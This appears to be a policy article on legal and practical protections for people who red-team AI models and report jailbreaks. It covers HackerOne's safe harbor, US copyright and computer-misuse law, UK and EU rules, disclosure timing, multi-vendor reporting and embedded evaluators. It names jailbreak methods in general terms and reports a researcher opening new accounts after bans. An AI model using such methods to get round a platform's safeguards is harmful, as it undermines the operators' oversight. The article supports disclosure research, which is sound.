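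Researchers have to design their tests to avoid harming anyone. The statement may not cover those who take sensitive data unnecessarily, withhold a finding until the company pays, or copy a model to create a competing product. Extraction research that isn't meant to produce a rival could therefore still be covered, but asking the company first, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI, is safer.

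Adopting the AI statement doesn't change a program's scope, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. A company can therefore allow jailbreak tests without paying for them. This is sensible, because most of the vendors' reasons for refusing payment, such as endless duplicates and the lack of a patch, don't justify threatening anyone with a lawsuit. But companies have to opt in to the AI statement, whereas HackerOne turns on the older one by default for new programs, so a researcher who sees a safe harbor badge should check which statement it refers to.

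A promise not to sue also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, criticizes leading companies for terms that forbade independent safety research. The same writers had published an open letter in March 2024, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, calling for a safe harbor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes two separate commitments, a legal safe harbor and a technical one that protects researchers from losing their accounts. HackerOne's statement provides the legal one. Its exemption from the terms of service should make a ban harder to justify, but the statement doesn't mention suspensions, and an automated system may suspend someone before any employee reviews the case.

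### The law in the United States

Two federal laws cause most of the concern. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits unauthorized access to computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

#### Copyright law and jailbreak prompts

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) records that the Librarian refused, largely because the Copyright Office had concluded that section 1201 wasn't what hindered the research.

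The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (2024) goes through the techniques researchers had described:

| Technique | Why the Office thought section 1201 didn't apply |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | The researcher gives the login system valid credentials and doesn't bypass it |
| Working around a limit on requests | The limit requires users to hold back, not to supply a key; spacing out requests complies with it |
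| Using a jailbreak prompt | Safeguards don't require a key either, and the system processes the prompt like any other |

Hacking the login system itself would be different. The Office also said it was not endorsing the practice of opening accounts in order to break the terms. The hardest case was a jailbreak that adds seemingly random text to a prompt, which looks more like breaking a technical control. The Office thought even this might not bypass a model's training any more than clever wording does.

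The Office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study, partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, twice banned a researcher who had reported copyright problems. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't have prevented either company from banning people.

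The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. Although it accepted that section 1201 didn't cover most of the activities, it thought some prompts might violate it, and it accepted researchers' evidence that the law discouraged their work. The Copyright Office has the better argument about ordinary jailbreak prompts, since they change what a model outputs without unlocking anything. But a court could disagree, and an exemption would have settled the matter for three years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* similarly concludes that researchers now have a good answer to a threat under section 1201 but still have no legal safe harbor.

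The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemption reviews. On October 28, 2026, it announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption for which it had a petition, except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The petitions it received, listed in *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), include one for good-faith security research. The Office grouped proposals for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, and opponents' on February 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

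#### Computer misuse law

In 2022, the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability".

That definition fits someone who gets an email assistant to leak a test file much better than it fits someone who measures whether the assistant ranks women lower, because a biased ranking isn't clearly a security flaw. The policy also restrains only federal prosecutors. It doesn't affect civil lawsuits under the CFAA or state laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so a company could still sue.

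The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the department was exploring protection for reports of AI flaws. In the meantime, researchers have had to rely partly on promises from private companies. CyberScoop described HackerOne's AI statement as an attempt to get companies to offer AI researchers protection similar to what the 2022 policy provides.

### The UK and the EU

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no specific defense for good-faith research. A clause to reform the Act was under consideration in September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the researcher-protection project disclose.io. An April issue mentioned a coming Home Office consultation. Until the law changes, permission from the system's owner is a British researcher's main protection.

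In the EU, protection from prosecution depends heavily on national law. On July 29, 2026, Latvia's Ministry of Defence began consulting on a draft law that would let researchers probe certain systems without asking the owner. According to *Policy Pulse*, the draft covers essential and important service providers and critical infrastructure, and lets researchers access only the data they need to find a vulnerability. It would help someone testing an AI vendor only if the vendor were in one of those groups.

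Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their products. *Policy Pulse* advised manufacturers to have a working disclosure policy by that date, which would give researchers a contact for their reports. The reporting duty doesn't protect researchers from prosecution or require manufacturers to pay them, and a jailbreak with no security impact probably wouldn't trigger it.

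### Can a researcher publish a refused report?

Private programs are the most restrictive. The confidentiality agreements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak programs could stop a participant from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. The companies have good reason to keep questions about biological weapons secret, but much less reason to hide that someone got past a safeguard.

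In public programs, researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing. IBM (2025) recommends waiting at least 30 days after a public fix. That works badly for a refused report, because a vendor that considers the behavior normal may never fix it. A fairer rule would let the researcher publish once the vendor has closed the report and had a reasonable chance to reconsider.

Researchers already publish reports that vendors refused. Mindgard described the Antigravity flaw six days after reporting it to Google, and Spira and colleagues printed the replies of all ten companies that answered. Publishing a jailbreak takes more care, because a vendor may refuse it as out of scope while agreeing that it is dangerous. A researcher can publish how often the method worked and on which models, but leave out the prompt and the harmful answers.

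Mentioning money and publication in the same message is risky. HackerOne's guidance excludes research conducted for extortion, and a researcher who offers to stay quiet in return for a bounty could lose the safe harbor even if the original test was harmless. The researcher can safely ask the vendor to reconsider and, in a separate message, tell it when they plan to publish.

Sometimes a vendor refuses to pay for a report and then fixes the flaw. Microsoft's Copilot rules allow public acknowledgement in this case if the report led to the fix. It can be hard to tell whether it did, because an AI attack may stop working after an unrelated model update. Dated tests from before and after the report are useful evidence. If they show that the vendor changed the specific setting or feature in the report, the researcher has good grounds to ask for a second review, as brutecat did over the YouTube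 leak.

### Which company should receive the report?

Researchers can't always tell whom to notify about a flaw in a product that runs on another company's model. Longpre and colleagues, who built the FLARE-AI reporting system, say researchers repeatedly asked them where to send flaws that involved several developers. Often the only option was to fill in several forms with different questions.

Developers said that a useful report has to identify the model, its version, and how the researcher accessed it. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through its API, and inside products such as Cursor. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

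A researcher can often narrow down the source of a flaw by trying the attack on the model directly. If the attack works only inside the application, the researcher should report it to the application's maker first. If it works in both places, the researcher should tell both companies, since the application's maker may be able to limit the damage before the model's maker can retrain the model.

A company that adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbor statement can authorize tests only of its own systems, so permission from the maker of an email assistant doesn't bind the company that supplies its model. Before GitHub passes the substance of a report to another affected company, it notifies the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against them. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. Other vendors could easily adopt these rules, which would make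 forwarding reports much less risky for the people who wrote them.

### Reporting systems outside the vendors

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes that developers publish fuller descriptions of what their models are meant to do and that an independent panel judge disputed reports, which would make researchers less dependent on one vendor's decision. A panel could have helped in the Antigravity case, where Google and Mindgard disagreed about what Google already knew. But vendors would have to agree to accept the panel's decisions, and a vendor that refuses many reports has less reason to agree.

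*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standard report forms, broader disclosure programs with legal protection, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every affected company.

FLARE-AI (2026) implements part of that plan in software. Researchers first answer a few questions to classify the flaw, then see only the fields that apply. FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. The researcher can download the report without FLARE-AI storing a copy, or send it to several recipients at once. While designing it, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

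FLARE-AI accepts every kind of AI flaw, including content issues that bounty programs refuse. The table compares it with some older systems that also take reports about any company's products, using Longpre and colleagues' survey:

| System | What it takes | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes |
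| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | No | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 | Yes | No |

Here a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, while an incident has already caused harm or broken a policy. The survey covers 12 systems, not including FLARE-AI. Only three allow anonymous reports, nine have arrangements for public disclosure, and eight have arrangements for coordinating with other organizations.

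A researcher can take a refused security flaw that affects several vendors to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long experience of getting companies to work together. The AI Incident Database suits a biased or false answer that has already hurt someone. FLARE-AI is most useful when the researcher doesn't know which companies are responsible. None of the three can force a vendor to fix anything, and none replaces a bounty.

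CVE records tell security teams what software to update. Most jailbreaks don't fit this system because customers can't install a software version that removes them. A planned amendment to the US defense bill would make the CVE program a permanent part of the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to a June issue of *Policy Pulse*. Senator Mark Warner has also proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve how AI security and safety incidents are tracked and processed.

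### Evaluators inside the companies

While outsiders were looking for somewhere to send their reports, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few chosen organizations much closer access. *Policy Pulse* reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing in early September 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four organizations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

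| | Private jailbreak bounties | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Applicants the company accepts | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | A model and a set of forbidden questions | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Restricted by a confidentiality agreement | METR publishes; Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | They publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

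The evaluators' right to publish is a big improvement on the bounty terms. A company can hide a bad result less easily if it can only remove details than if researchers need its permission to publish. How much less easily depends on what it removes, since a report that a safeguard failed is much less useful if readers can't tell which safeguard. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

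Embedded evaluators can also study problems that bounty hunters can't, such as how a company tests a model before release. But the companies choose the evaluators, and there are a few dozen of them at most, too few to look for everything that millions of users might run into. Someone who finds a jailbreak at home still has to use the public channels.
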